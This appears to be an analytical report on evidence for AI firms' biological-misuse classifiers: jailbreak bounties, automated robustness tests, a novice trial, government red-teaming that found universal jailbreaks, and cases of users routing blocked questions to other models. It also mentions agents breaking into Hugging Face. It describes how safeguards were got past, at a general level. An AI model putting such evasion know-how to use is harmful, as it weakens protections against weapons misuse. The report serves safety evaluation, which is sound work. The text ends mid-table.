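The formula also treats every hour as equal, which is its least realistic assumption. Ten people who each spend five hours learning how a classifier behaves are unlikely to get as far as one person who spends fifty. The 183 active participants in 2024 averaged about 26 hours each, less than the 33 hours the fastest winner of the public challenge needed.

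Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that no one in the bounty found a jailbreak that got fully detailed answers to every question past the cascade of two classifiers. Experts working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks, with substantial effort and automated tools, so a bounty can miss what more skilled and better-equipped attackers would find. Anthropic has also had government institutes test its classifiers, and its *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* credits them with finding vulnerabilities before release.

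Partial results deserve more attention. A bounty can end with no universal jailbreak even when nine reports each contain answers to more than six of ten questions. Missing three or four answers could seriously hinder the beginner in Anthropic's threat model, but not a trained biologist stuck at one step.

How reassuring 50 hours is also depends on the attacker. It is little more than a working week, though a beginner at both biology and jailbreaking would probably take far longer or give up. But an attacker can use a method that someone else has published or sold, so the time the firm takes to notice and repair a jailbreak matters as much as the time an attacker needs to find one. Anthropic came close to saying this in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (June 2026), where it wrote that preventing every universal jailbreak was probably impossible and that its goal was to make the remaining ones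 slow and costly enough to catch before anyone used them at scale.

According to the same announcement, an external bounty on Fable 5 had found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. Anthropic gave that result for its cybersecurity classifiers, so it is not evidence about the much broader biology classifiers released with the same model. The test was also fairly short. By the formula above, finding none in 1,000 hours only makes it unlikely that a universal jailbreak takes less than about 330 hours to find on average.

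A bounty that someone wins can be more useful than one nobody wins, because the firm learns about a flaw it can repair. The $55,000 Anthropic paid in February 2025 probably improved its safeguards. A bounty without a winner is most informative when the firm also publishes the hours spent, the number of active participants and the best partial result, as Anthropic did for its 2024 programme. Without these details, outsiders cannot tell whether the safeguard was strong or few capable people entered.

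Outsiders also find it hard to settle disputes over jailbreaks. According to Kovacs, a journalist at SecurityWeek, a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, and Anthropic replied that some of the examples had not come from the model and that the others contained only general information already in public sources. Anthropic also said that a wider review of recent use had found no sign of anyone getting genuinely dangerous content past the safeguards. That may well be right, but Anthropic was judging its own product, and it has good reason to keep secret the marking schemes it uses to decide what counts as dangerous.

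## Other evidence on whether the classifiers work

Bounty results depend on who takes part and how long they keep trying. Anthropic therefore also ran automated tests, which it could repeat on each new version of its classifiers. Government institutes attacked the classifiers too, with more inside knowledge than bounty participants get. By 2026, Anthropic had records of what some real users did when the classifiers blocked them.

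### Automated tests before release

In its May 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic described two kinds of test of the classifiers it was preparing to release with Claude Opus 4. Coverage tests measured how much harmful biology the classifiers recognised in plain questions, and robustness tests measured how well they recognised harmful questions hidden inside known jailbreaks. In both, a question counted as blocked if a classifier stopped either the question or the model's answer.

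| Test | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage: WMDP | A public question set that stands in for knowledge useful to weapons makers | 64.6% blocked |
| Coverage: Virology Capabilities Test | SecureBio's practical troubleshooting questions | 72.3% blocked |
| Coverage: Anthropic's planning trial | Prompts from an internal trial about planning an attack | 100% blocked |
| Robustness: known jailbreaks | About 10,000 disguised versions of 25 harmful biology questions | 99.7% blocked |
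| Robustness: earlier bounty attacks | Attacks that had drawn detailed answers in an earlier bounty | 98.3%, against 93.1% for an earlier system |

The Virology Capabilities Test and WMDP both leave out the most hazardous material, and some of the remaining questions are harmless enough for a classifier to let through, so Anthropic did not expect to block all of WMDP. The two results are hard to interpret because the 35.4 per cent of WMDP questions that passed could be harmless, dangerous ones that the classifiers missed, or a mix of both. SecureBio avoided this problem in its 2026 test by having experts decide beforehand which questions a model should refuse.

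The 100 per cent result is more relevant because the prompts came from an exercise that resembled what an attacker would do. But Anthropic designed both the exercise and the classifiers around the same idea of an attack, so the result is good evidence that the classifiers covered that kind of attack but only weak evidence about how they handle other kinds.

For the test of known jailbreaks, Anthropic left out disguises so complicated that even a model without safeguards could not answer the question inside them. The classifiers missed about 30 of the 10,000 remaining examples. Whether that matters depends on how the misses were spread. Suppose each disguise appeared once with each of the 25 questions. A disguise that got past the classifiers every time would be a universal jailbreak, and it would account for 25 of the 30 misses. The same overall rate could also come from misses scattered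 over many disguises, none of which an attacker could rely on.

Anthropic's description of the robustness tests also refers to answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), which is older than the model the classifiers would guard. A stronger model may be able to follow instructions that confuse a weaker one, and UK AISI later warned that a more capable model can be easier to attack if its safeguards don't improve too.

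Anthropic was unsure whether its smaller release classifiers would be as robust as the earlier ones. On this set of attacks, the new system caught 98.3 per cent and the earlier system caught 93.1 per cent, so the earlier system missed about four times as many. This is encouraging, because the earlier system had survived thousands of hours of red-teaming without a known universal jailbreak. However, people wrote these attacks to beat an early version of the classifiers, so the test can't show how hard the new system's own weaknesses are to find.

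### How quickly a classifier can learn a new attack

Anthropic's retraining test measured how well the firm could repair a classifier after learning about an attack. Training on variations of older attacks cut the success rate of later attacks from 11 per cent to 0.53 per cent, but it also raised false positives on advanced biology.

Splitting the prompts by date was sensible, because a firm has to defend against future attacks using data from past ones. But the later attackers were working against the old classifier. Had they faced the retrained one, they would have seen their usual methods fail and tried others. The test therefore shows that retraining stops people who keep using variations on a known method, which is a large part of what a firm needs if a jailbreak spreads online.

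Anthropic said that making the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one to two hours, though putting it into the product could take days. On these figures, computation would rarely be why a fix was slow. Staff would also have to notice the attack, understand it and check that the fix did not block too many legitimate users.

### The trial with 24 novices

Anthropic gave a jailbreak to beginners to test whether it would help them, because passing an automated test doesn't show this. It recruited 24 people who had studied STEM subjects but had no experience in biology, and asked them to write a detailed plan for acquiring an infectious virus. They had up to 16 hours over two to three days. Experienced biosecurity specialists then graded the plans against a marking scheme written in advance.

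Anthropic divided the participants into three groups of eight:

- One group had only internet search.
- One group had a helpful-only model.
- One group had a model with safeguards and a tool that applied a jailbreak, written by an expert red-teamer, whenever they wanted it.

The helpful-only group scored significantly higher than the internet group and the jailbreak group, and the difference between those two was not statistically significant. Anthropic concluded that this jailbreak got answers out of the model but made them much less useful.

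The finding that the jailbreak group did worse than the helpful-only group is the more reliable of the two. Technical problems had delayed the jailbreak group's access to the model and the tool, so Anthropic gave that group three days instead of two. Any advantage from the extra day should have narrowed the gap, although some of that day may only have made up for lost time.

The finding that the jailbreak was no better than internet search is weaker, because a trial this small can easily miss a real difference. Even if the jailbreak had raised scores by one standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores vary within a group), which is a large effect, a trial with two groups of eight would detect a statistically significant difference a little less than half the time.

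The trial also tested only one jailbreak. Anthropic warned against assuming the result applied to all jailbreaks, and UK AISI has since described some that reduce the model's capability very little.

### One day in five to ten

In May 2025, Anthropic forecast that effective public jailbreaks would be available on at most 10–20% of days, or about 36 to 73 days a year. It counted a jailbreak as public if someone could readily find it by searching the internet for a word such as "jailbreak".

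The share of days depends on how often public jailbreaks appear and how long each one lasts:

share of days = (jailbreaks per year × days until repair) ÷ 365

If Anthropic fixed each jailbreak in ten days, as it hoped to do for ordinary attacks, seven could appear in a year without exceeding the upper limit of one day in five. If fixes took two months, which Anthropic thought possible for attacks that exposed a basic design flaw, the second jailbreak of the year would exceed the limit.

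Anthropic checked the forecast itself in early 2026, in its first Risk Report to cover biological weapons, and the forecast held comfortably on the evidence it reported. Anthropic had not learned of any publicly known universal jailbreak since May 2025. The companies it pays to watch private forums and black markets had not found one either, though Anthropic admitted that they might just have failed to get into the right places.

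Anthropic had learned of universal jailbreaks through its bounty and from outside red-teamers, and these "took longer to remediate than we had hoped". It had fixed all but the most recent, which it was still working on, and promised to return to the subject in its next Risk Report. The forecast had therefore held because nobody had published a jailbreak, rather than because Anthropic could fix one quickly. If one of the privately reported jailbreaks had been made public, it might have stayed usable for longer than the 2025 report assumed.

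No outside body is known to have checked the forecast. Anyone can check the public part by searching for a jailbreak, but an outsider would find it much harder to establish how many attackers have one and keep quiet. Anthropic had listed offline monitoring, the slower analysis of conversations after they end, as a way to find such people. It said in the Risk Report that it had given this measure less emphasis because the results were not "actionable enough to prioritize". That may have been a reasonable use of staff time, but it left the firm with one fewer way to find out if its forecast was wrong.

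According to the Risk Report, one large life sciences company could use up to 10,000 exemptions from the classifiers, and a few hundred other users also had exemptions. Anthropic also didn't require the classifiers on classified US government networks, where it offered its models to any authorised user it had the capacity to serve. It considered misuse of an exemption unlikely but "not implausible", and expected to grant more exemptions. In November 2025 it began granting exemptions at large organisations to named employees who needed them instead of to the whole organisation, which reduces the number of exempt accounts a thief could steal.

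### Government testers

UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), have tested safeguards under voluntary agreements with the firms. Anthropic and OpenAI each published an account of this work on 12 September 2025.

Anthropic gave both institutes several versions of its classifiers, before and after release, including those on Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. The testers could see the classifiers' scores, the design documents and the detailed rules on prohibited content, and could practise on models with no safeguards. They found a range of weaknesses, including universal jailbreaks. Anthropic patched some individually, but one jailbreak exposed a more general weakness that led the company to restructure its safeguards.

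OpenAI described a similar arrangement with UK AISI for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5. The institute tested prototypes, OpenAI strengthened them, and the institute tested them again, with the two teams meeting about once a week. UK AISI's testers could read the reasoning of OpenAI's monitor and switch off individual safeguards to examine the others. They produced more than a dozen detailed reports of vulnerabilities, which led OpenAI to change its product, its enforcement of bans and the training of its classifiers. According to OpenAI, the institute believed the safeguards were substantially stronger by the end.

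CAISI had evaluated what OpenAI's models could do in biology and chemistry, but the safeguards work that OpenAI described concerned the security of ChatGPT agent, so it is not evidence about the biological classifiers. CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT agent that could have let an attacker take over a user's session, and OpenAI fixed both within one business day.

Testers with this much access should find flaws faster than a real attacker, so the number they found overstates how easy the systems were to beat from outside. Their access also helped the firms learn about flaws that a bounty might have missed. The main weakness of the two accounts as evidence is that the firms wrote them and chose which findings to describe. Neither firm reported how many hours the institutes needed.

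In December 2025, UK AISI published an overview of its first two years of testing (*Frontier AI Trends report factsheet*, 2025). The institute compared two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known jailbreak for biological misuse on the first system, while the second required a new jailbreak and more than seven hours of expert work, about 40 times as long. The institute expected that a novice would take far longer.

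This is the clearest outside evidence that the extra safeguards have some effect. But it compares two systems that the institute did not name, so it can't show how much any one firm improved. The measure is how often a model complied with a harmful request, and the institute cautioned that compliance doesn't show whether the information was accurate or usable by a novice.

UK AISI also reported that it had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested, and that with these jailbreaks the systems gave prohibited information about as accurately as a similar model without safeguards. Anthropic had argued that most jailbreaks make a model's answers worse, and its novice trial supported that for one jailbreak. Both can be right, since a specialist team has the skill and time to refine a jailbreak until it barely worsens the answers, while most people who look for one stop as soon as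 it works. Firms therefore shouldn't count on a drop in answer quality to protect them from skilled attackers.

The institute found that progress had been uneven. Basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems, and even well-defended systems were usually much easier to attack on subjects other than biology. In a separate competition on the security of AI agents, differences in capability explained only about 10 per cent of the variation in how well models resisted attacks. The institute concluded that the strength of a model's safeguards depended mostly on how much effort its developer had put into them.

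In February 2026, UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported an automated attack that produced universal jailbreaks against both Anthropic's classifiers and OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5. The institute told both firms before publishing, and both developed measures against the attack. Anthropic confirmed that it knew of no earlier fully automated attack that had succeeded under the same conditions, and that the result would have counted as a universal jailbreak in its bounty. OpenAI confirmed that this was also the first automated attack to succeed against its classifier, under a narrower definition of "automated".

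The finding weakens any claim that the classifiers can hold off a skilled, well-resourced attacker, but it has less bearing on the beginners they were mainly built to stop. UK AISI spent months developing the attack, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with the institute's help. The institute also withheld some of the details. The institute's accounts were exempt from bans, but OpenAI would probably have closed an ordinary account after repeated flags.

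UK AISI recommended that firms look for suspicious patterns across many interactions, because a defence that judges each interaction separately is hard to protect against this kind of attack. OpenAI's systems for finding patterns across conversations, which it described in July 2026, fit that advice. Anthropic's decision to put less weight on offline monitoring, which it disclosed at about the same time as UK AISI's finding, is harder to reconcile with the advice.

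### Scientists whom Anthropic investigated

All of this evidence comes from tests in which the attackers were volunteers or professionals. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers many kinds of misuse by real users and includes five cases in which scientists used Claude for work that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic said that, to its knowledge, no private company had publicly shared this kind of evidence before. It did not name the institutions or countries, and said it was not accusing the scientists of intending harm.

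| Case | Work | What the classifiers did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A grant application for research on making the chikungunya virus more transmissible | Blocked the requests |
| 2 | Planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals | Kept the work off the stronger models |
| 3 | A grant application on how the family of viruses that includes smallpox evades immunity | Did not block |
| 4 | A catalogue of venom molecules and software to improve them, aimed at new medicines | Mostly did not block |
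| 5 | Computer redesign of several toxins for a national research programme | Mostly did not block |

The first case began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with the grant application. The research could have served vaccine development, but it aimed to enhance a virus, and the applicants planned to do it at a military research institute. Anthropic investigated and found that the request had come through a platform serving dozens of life scientists in regions where Anthropic doesn't offer its models. It closed the accounts, but the platform's operator returned within days. The operator then changed the platform so that biology questions Claude would refuse went to a rival firm's model, and used Claude to write much of the code. The chikungunya research also continued, with Claude helping to edit its written results.

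The classifier recognised and refused the dangerous request, and it alerted Anthropic's investigators to an operation they might not otherwise have found. But it did not stop the research, and the scientists could take their blocked questions to another company.

In the second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, using only Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic said its classifiers would have blocked the work on stronger models. It judged Claude's help limited and mainly clerical, although that help included analysing data and designing the study, which most biologists would not call clerical. In 2025 Anthropic had suggested Sonnet 4 for requests its newer model blocked, which is safe only if the older model is too weak to give dangerous help.

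In the third case, Claude Opus 5 drafted the grant application in about an hour, including the hypothesis, experimental design and statistical plan. The project aimed to weaken a virus by removing a gene, and the classifiers allowed it. Anthropic pointed out that the same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen the gene's effect. In the fourth and fifth cases, it said the classifiers allowed the work "by design", because they exist to keep novices from making known weapons capable of catastrophe. The researchers in both cases were experts working on new compounds.

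Two blocked cases out of five is not a measure of recall, because Anthropic chose the cases to illustrate different problems and the list omits any misuse that neither the classifiers nor the investigators noticed. None of the cases involved Claude Fable 5, so they can't show how well its much broader classifiers work. Those classifiers may have kept users like these away, or the users may have preferred models that answered more of their questions.

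### Why Anthropic could not establish intent

The classifiers assess content, and in all five cases the content was consistent with legitimate science. A study of how bird flu adapts to mammals could help health authorities recognise a dangerous strain early, but it could also help someone create one. Anthropic noted that people who openly state a harmful purpose are usually unsophisticated. A competent weapons programme would present its questions as ordinary research, and its scientists might believe that this was true. The Soviet Biopreparat programme employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought their work was basic or defensive.

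Anthropic therefore looked at evidence from outside the conversations, such as links to military or state institutions and efforts to hide who was asking. In the fifth case, the researcher told Claude to describe a toxin and viral proteins vaguely in progress reports. That is suspicious, though scientists also keep unpublished work vague to protect it from competitors.

Concealment is limited evidence of harmful intent, because Anthropic does not sell its models in these regions and any scientist there who wants to use Claude has to hide their location, whether they study toxins or crop yields. When Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to what it called adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

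Anthropic concluded that a classifier alone can't both permit beneficial work and prevent harm in highly technical areas, and that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological abilities is through programmes for trusted users. The cases support the first conclusion well. The second also suits Anthropic's interests, since it was already running such a programme. The first case shows the limits of these programmes, because the scientists' institution might have passed a credential check while planning the work that worried Anthropic.

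Anthropic closed the accounts in the fourth and fifth cases because the users were in regions it does not serve, which shows how little it could prove. A scientist doing the same work in a country where Anthropic sells Claude would not have broken that rule, and the classifiers would have allowed most of the work.

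## Do the costs show that safety practice tightened?

Anthropic and OpenAI, and less visibly Google, gave something up to run these safeguards: computing power, some biologists' goodwill and the time of the staff who vet exemptions. One might infer that safety practice tightened even while the firms competed. Tightening means that a firm adopts stricter safeguards than it had before and keeps them when they cost it something. The inference has five premises:

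1. A firm that was cutting safety to compete would not accept costly safeguards.
2. The biological safeguards were costly to the firms and their users.
3. The firms chose the safeguards, and nobody compelled them.
4. The firms kept the safeguards when they hurt.
5. The cost bought protection, not only the appearance of it.

The argument treats cost as evidence about a firm's motives, and the evidence is stronger when a careless firm would be less likely to pay:

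odds after = odds before × (S ÷ C)

An expensive safeguard is stronger evidence that a firm takes safety seriously than a cheap one, because a firm cutting safety to compete is less likely to adopt the expensive one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a firm is equally likely to be serious or careless, and that a serious firm would adopt either of two safeguards 90 per cent of the time. A careless firm would adopt one costing a fifth of its serving bill 10 per cent of the time, and one costing a hundredth 60 per cent of the time. Seeing the firm adopt the expensive safeguard raises the chance that it is serious from 50 to 90 per cent, but seeing it adopt the cheap one raises the chance only to 60 per cent. The cheap one may still stop just as many attackers.

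### The starting point in 2023 and 2024

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, when large language models were "essentially chat interfaces" (Anthropic, 2026). Its safeguards against misuse for models at that level were usage rules, published model cards, refusal training, automated detection of misuse and a bounty for universal jailbreaks. It relied mainly on refusal training, and almost anyone could find a jailbreak that defeated it. In May 2025, Anthropic noted that guarding a model with classifiers was still not the standard approach.

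The change was under way by October 2024. Anthropic's log of policy revisions (Anthropic, 2026) includes a plan from that month for four layers of protection: access controls, live classifiers on requests and answers, slower monitoring afterwards, and a procedure for fixing jailbreaks. The plan described a classifier that updates its score at each token, and a cheap model that passes suspicious content to a stronger one. Anthropic called the plan non-binding, but seven months later it had put a version of every layer into use. It then gave the slower monitoring less priority.

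OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted safety frameworks broadly similar to Anthropic's within months of its 2023 policy. By the end of 2025 all three firms had put extra biological safeguards on their most capable models. These steps show that practice became stricter. It is harder to tell whether the firms kept to it when that meant giving something up, and what we can learn from their willingness to do so.

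### Whether a firm cutting corners would have paid

A firm can spend more on one kind of safety while neglecting another. OpenAI had been running its biology monitors for about a year when its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The break-in did not make the monitors any less strict, but the monitors were little evidence of how carefully OpenAI handled its own agents.

Something similar may have happened inside Anthropic. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a long personal account, Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of the firm's policy that year, worries that the effort to protect model weights drew attention away from the "unsexy" side of security, the many small improvements that help against all sorts of threats. On his account, the firm did put resources into stricter safeguards, but some of those resources may have come from other safety work.

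Anthropic had also reserved the right to lower its requirements if another developer passed a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards. This right appears in a footnote to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the version in force when Claude Opus 4 came out. Anthropic reasoned that its own addition to the risk would then be small. It promised that if it lowered its requirements, it would publicly acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. Given this clause, Anthropic can't claim that competition has no influence on its safeguards. But it kept its biological classifiers while, as Amodei complained, some other developers had none.

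The first premise is more convincing when applied to how much the firms knew. Anthropic activated its safeguards without having found that Opus 4 needed them, and kept the option of removing them if later tests were reassuring. Karnofsky reports that more than nine months later, after a well-resourced randomised trial, the firm still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high and couldn't show that it was low. A company looking for an excuse to drop the classifiers could have used that ambiguity, but Anthropic paid for them throughout.

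### How much the firms gave up

Compute costs are the weakest evidence of sacrifice. Anthropic says its newer classifiers add roughly 1 per cent in compute overhead, compared with 23.7 per cent for the first research system. In May 2025, before that improvement, it described the overhead as "only moderate". In February 2026 it wrote that it had put the ASL-3 safeguards in place "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company".

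Anthropic had aimed to limit the costs of its safeguards. In its 2025 safeguards report, it rejected any reading of its policy that would require measures whose costs were disproportionate to their benefits. In the policy itself, Anthropic promised that if a model needed ASL-3 protection before the safeguards were ready, it would choose, among equally safe stopgaps, the one that changed customers' experience least.

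The organisational cost was probably larger. Karnofsky lists what the classifiers required of people outside the research team:

- Engineers had to build them into the production systems and keep those systems up to date as the classifiers changed.
- Other staff had to deal with customers annoyed by false positives and rule on requests for exemptions.
- The firm had to make sure that partners selling its models on other platforms ran the same classifiers.

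These people worked in different departments, had other priorities and disagreed about what was dangerous. The Responsible Scaling Officer met regularly with many of them. A cost given as a percentage of inference doesn't include these differences or meetings.

ASL-3 also required stronger protection against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic described more than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people must authorise access to weights, and limits on how fast data can leave its secure systems. A full set of weights is very large, so these limits would give staff time to notice a theft. Anthropic expected security and related work to occupy 5 to 10 per cent of its employees. Much of that spending would have made sense even without concern about biology, since the weights are the firm's most valuable property.

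Most of the disruption to users fell on biologists. They are a small share of Anthropic's customers, so the firm could obstruct them without losing much revenue, and it exempted some of the organisations that would have lost most. The refusals are therefore limited evidence of sacrifice, though Anthropic did give up sales in a field that it describes as the greatest opportunity for AI to do good.

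The fall in compute cost doesn't mean the classifiers became less effective, since Anthropic's cheapest system showed no sign in testing of being weaker than the costlier ones. A firm that planned to abandon its classifiers would have had little reason to pay researchers to make them cheaper, so the research is some evidence of commitment. But because it lowered the running costs, those costs are now weaker evidence of commitment than they were.

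### Whether anyone compelled the firms

The dates suggest that the firms acted by choice. The European Union's duties for general-purpose AI models began to apply on 2 August 2025. They require providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, which include help with weapons. Anthropic had activated its safeguards in May, OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent in July, and the model card for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think is dated 1 August.

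The firms had known for a year that the duties were coming, so the dates don't rule out the law as a motive, especially for Google. Anthropic's safeguards are harder to explain by the law, because Anthropic committed in 2023, before the EU adopted it, to stricter protection once its models reached a capability threshold.

The firms also influenced the lawmakers. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that adopted frameworks like Anthropic's. They describe these frameworks as a foundation for the EU rules, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. The laws mainly require developers to publish and follow a plan for catastrophic risks. Developers choose the safeguards themselves, so a firm could comply without building classifiers like Anthropic's.

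Governments had applied softer pressure earlier. Anthropic made voluntary commitments, with no fines for breaking them, to the White House in 2023 and at the Seoul AI summit in 2024, and it said its policy helped it meet them. By Anthropic's account, the US political climate then shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth. Federal pressure was therefore probably weakest in the year when the firms spent most on these safeguards.

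Since August 2025 the law has made it harder to tell whether a firm keeps its safeguards by choice. Anthropic now has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal obligations, so it can revise its voluntary policy without necessarily changing what it has promised regulators. If it loosened the voluntary policy but kept the classifiers, an outsider could not easily tell how much the law had influenced the decision to keep them.

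Liability gives a firm a different reason to act. A developer whose model had helped with a biological attack could expect lawsuits, criminal investigations and emergency legislation, whatever its policy said. Even a firm that cared only about its own survival might pay 1 per cent of its compute bill to make that less likely. But rivals without classifiers faced the same danger, so liability can't be the whole explanation.

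Commercial motives are also hard to separate from safety motives. A bank or software company loses almost nothing when a classifier blocks virology questions, and it may prefer a supplier with a reputation for caution. The safeguards could therefore have helped sales to most of Anthropic's customers. There are no public figures on how many customers chose Claude for this reason, and Karnofsky mentions customers mainly as a source of complaints.

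He thinks the policies worked because a company finds it embarrassing to miss a standard it has publicly linked to safety, a motive between free choice and compulsion. This pressure was self-imposed. It depended on the public remembering the standard and on the company being reluctant to rewrite it, and Anthropic rewrote its standard several times.

### What Anthropic kept and what it dropped

The table sets revisions of Anthropic's policy beside what happened to its biological safeguards.

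| Date | Change to the written policy | Biological safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic made the ASL-3 requirements less prescriptive and tied them to outcomes | Planned but not yet in use |
| 31 March 2025 | It dropped a promise to define the tests for each level before reaching the one below | In testing |
| 14 May 2025 | It narrowed the list of thieves that ASL-3 security must stop | Live classifiers followed eight days later |
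| 24 February 2026 | It dropped the implied pledge to pause, and made its ASL-3 protections unconditional | Unchanged |
| 26 May 2026 | It revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons | Much broader classifiers followed two weeks later |

On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, which is meant to stop most attackers from stealing model weights. The earlier wording excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new wording excluded every employee who has, or can request, access to systems that process the weights, as well as anyone a state has compromised. Anthropic argued that neither the capabilities nor the threats at this level justified protection against such people.

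Anthropic's argument is partly convincing for biology. It was worried about large numbers of beginners getting help, and a thief inside the company could cause that only by spreading the stolen model widely. But a stolen model has no classifiers. Anthropic also made the revision just over a week before declaring that it met the standard. It may have been unable to meet the older wording, or it may have met it with temporary measures or thought it was only clarifying what it had always intended. Anthropic has not said how many employees the exclusion covers, so outsiders can't judge how large the change was.

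Karnofsky says that Anthropic staff disagreed about what ASL-3 security was meant to achieve. Some believed it should stop even a technically skilled colleague with authorised access, which he considers unrealistic in the time available. Others had a lower bar in mind, which he thinks the company probably met even without its new limits on outgoing data. If staff understood the standard in two ways, the public was unlikely to know what the company had promised.

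The journalist Garrison Lovely reported another lapse that month. His Obsolete article *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that Anthropic had promised in 2023 to define the next safety level, ASL-4, by the time it reached ASL-3. Version 2.2 describes the capabilities that would require ASL-4 but leaves the safeguards for "a future update". Anthropic disputed the report, but its March 2025 changelog records the decision to drop the related promise about tests, on the grounds that thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels".

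Anthropic made the largest revision to its policy in February 2026. It had called the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards, which implied that it would pause if it fell short. The new version has no such language. Anthropic said the change was "driven by a collective action problem", because the overall risk depends on every developer and a firm that stopped alone would fall behind less careful ones. It also argued that it could not tell clearly from its tests when a model had crossed a threshold, and that no company could meet the highest security levels without government help.

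The same revision made Anthropic's commitment to biological classifiers firmer. The older policy would have let it lower any safeguard if a rival lacked an equivalent. Anthropic now promises to maintain at least its ASL-3 protections, including classifiers, for models that reach its chemical and biological thresholds, regardless of what competitors do. Williams and Freund stress that it lowered none of its existing safeguards. They add that it promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's more effective safeguards when the cost is similar.

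Anthropic's promise no longer includes a pledge to pause. Williams and Freund point out that it is unclear whether the company would stop if it could not keep up the protections it still promises. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, but it did not commit to doing so.

The May 2026 revision resembles the one a year earlier in its timing. Anthropic changed its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons two weeks before it released Claude Fable 5, and judged that the model fell short of the revised threshold. It said the revision tracked the danger more closely, and no public evidence shows that the older wording would have led to a different verdict. Even so, changing a threshold shortly before applying it makes the verdict harder to trust.

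Fable 5 is also the best evidence that Anthropic would accept some harm to itself, since it kept the model's broad biology blocks in place through weeks of ridicule. Delaying the whole release would probably have hurt it more, though. Anthropic's 2025 policy had listed "downgrading to a less-capable model in a particular domain" among the stopgaps for a model whose safeguards weren't ready, and the switch to Opus was such a downgrade.

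Anthropic's relaxation of August 2026 doesn't look like a retreat from its main aim, because dual-use research stayed blocked. The announcement described the danger in stronger terms than Anthropic had used in 2025. It said that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor significant uplift, and cited a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological or chemical programmes. But Anthropic hasn't published a recall figure for the new classifier, so outsiders can't rule out that it gave up some safety in response to user complaints.

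### "Significant obstacles" and rivals without classifiers

Anthropic's policy required safeguards that made the company "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" a model's dangerous abilities. More specifically, it required red-teaming to show that realistic attackers were "highly unlikely" to get consistent help. In its May 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic interpreted the whole standard to mean identifying the most likely ways a model could help someone obtain and use a weapon, and putting "significant obstacles" in the way.

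Anthropic called this reading "largely qualitative." It argued that a numerical target for the remaining risk would have been guesswork, because no one has solid statistics on how often AI would help people make such weapons. It also rejected two stricter readings, one that would cover every possible path to harm and one that would require safeguards to work every time. It pointed out that the policy provides for repairing jailbreaks, which would make no sense if the policy allowed none.

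Those two alternatives are easy to reject, because no safeguard could satisfy them. Anthropic could have chosen something in between, such as a minimum number of hours that a skilled attacker must spend to find a universal jailbreak, which it had just measured in its public challenge. In a footnote to the policy, Anthropic rightly explains that the right pass mark depends on how well the firm monitors its systems and how quickly it repairs them, but a firm could set a pass mark for the combination. Anthropic wrote the standard, interpreted it and ruled that it had complied, and without a pass mark a reader can't tell which test result would have counted as a failure.

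The forecast that public jailbreaks would be available on no more than one day in five provides some of the missing evidence. Events could have proved it wrong, and Anthropic later checked it, though no outsider did.

The evidence is favourable if the standard is only "significant obstacles". UK AISI needed about 40 times as long to jailbreak the stronger of two systems it compared, and Anthropic's small trial suggested that one jailbreak gave beginners little help. The evidence is mixed if the standard is "robust to persistent attempts", because UK AISI eventually found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested. The safeguards made misuse slower and harder, which matters more against beginners than against a team of specialists.

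How much this protects the public also depends on what else an attacker can use. As a rough guide:

added protection = s × (A − B)

Here A is how much a dangerous person could do with the protected model if it had no safeguards, B is how much they could do with the best unprotected alternative, and s is the share of the difference that the classifiers deny them. In an invented example where A is 50 and s is 0.9, the classifiers remove 27 points of danger if B is 20. If B is 45, they remove only 4.5 points, though they work just as well and cost the same.

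Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are the clearest case of an unprotected alternative. The developer can't make people run a classifier alongside a model on their own computers. Anthropic acknowledged that anyone who can retrain a model can probably also strip its refusal training, and that a firm that released weights might be unable to meet its red-teaming standard. A closed model without comparable classifiers raises B in the same way. In one case Anthropic investigated in 2026, the operator of a research platform sent a rival's model the biology questions that Claude would refuse, and the research continued.

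This objection is weaker the further the protected model is ahead of open-weight models. If the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by some months, classifiers on the closed ones keep the newest abilities from beginners for about that long, and health agencies can use that time to prepare. The same reasoning supports stricter safeguards on the most capable models and lighter ones on older models, which is roughly how Anthropic has applied them. It gives little support to strict blocking on a model that is no better at biology than the best open-weight model.

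A safeguard can also be worth having because other companies copy it. Anthropic hoped for what it calls a race to the top, in which one firm's standards put pressure on the rest, and it points out that some other companies now run similar classifiers. OpenAI's and Google's safeguards are consistent with that hope, but each firm had its own policy and capability tests, and neither has credited Anthropic with influencing its decision.

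### The three firms compared

The evidence for tightening differs a good deal between the firms, partly because they publish such different amounts.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | Refusal training, usage rules, detection of misuse and a bounty | Mainly refusal training | Mainly refusal training |
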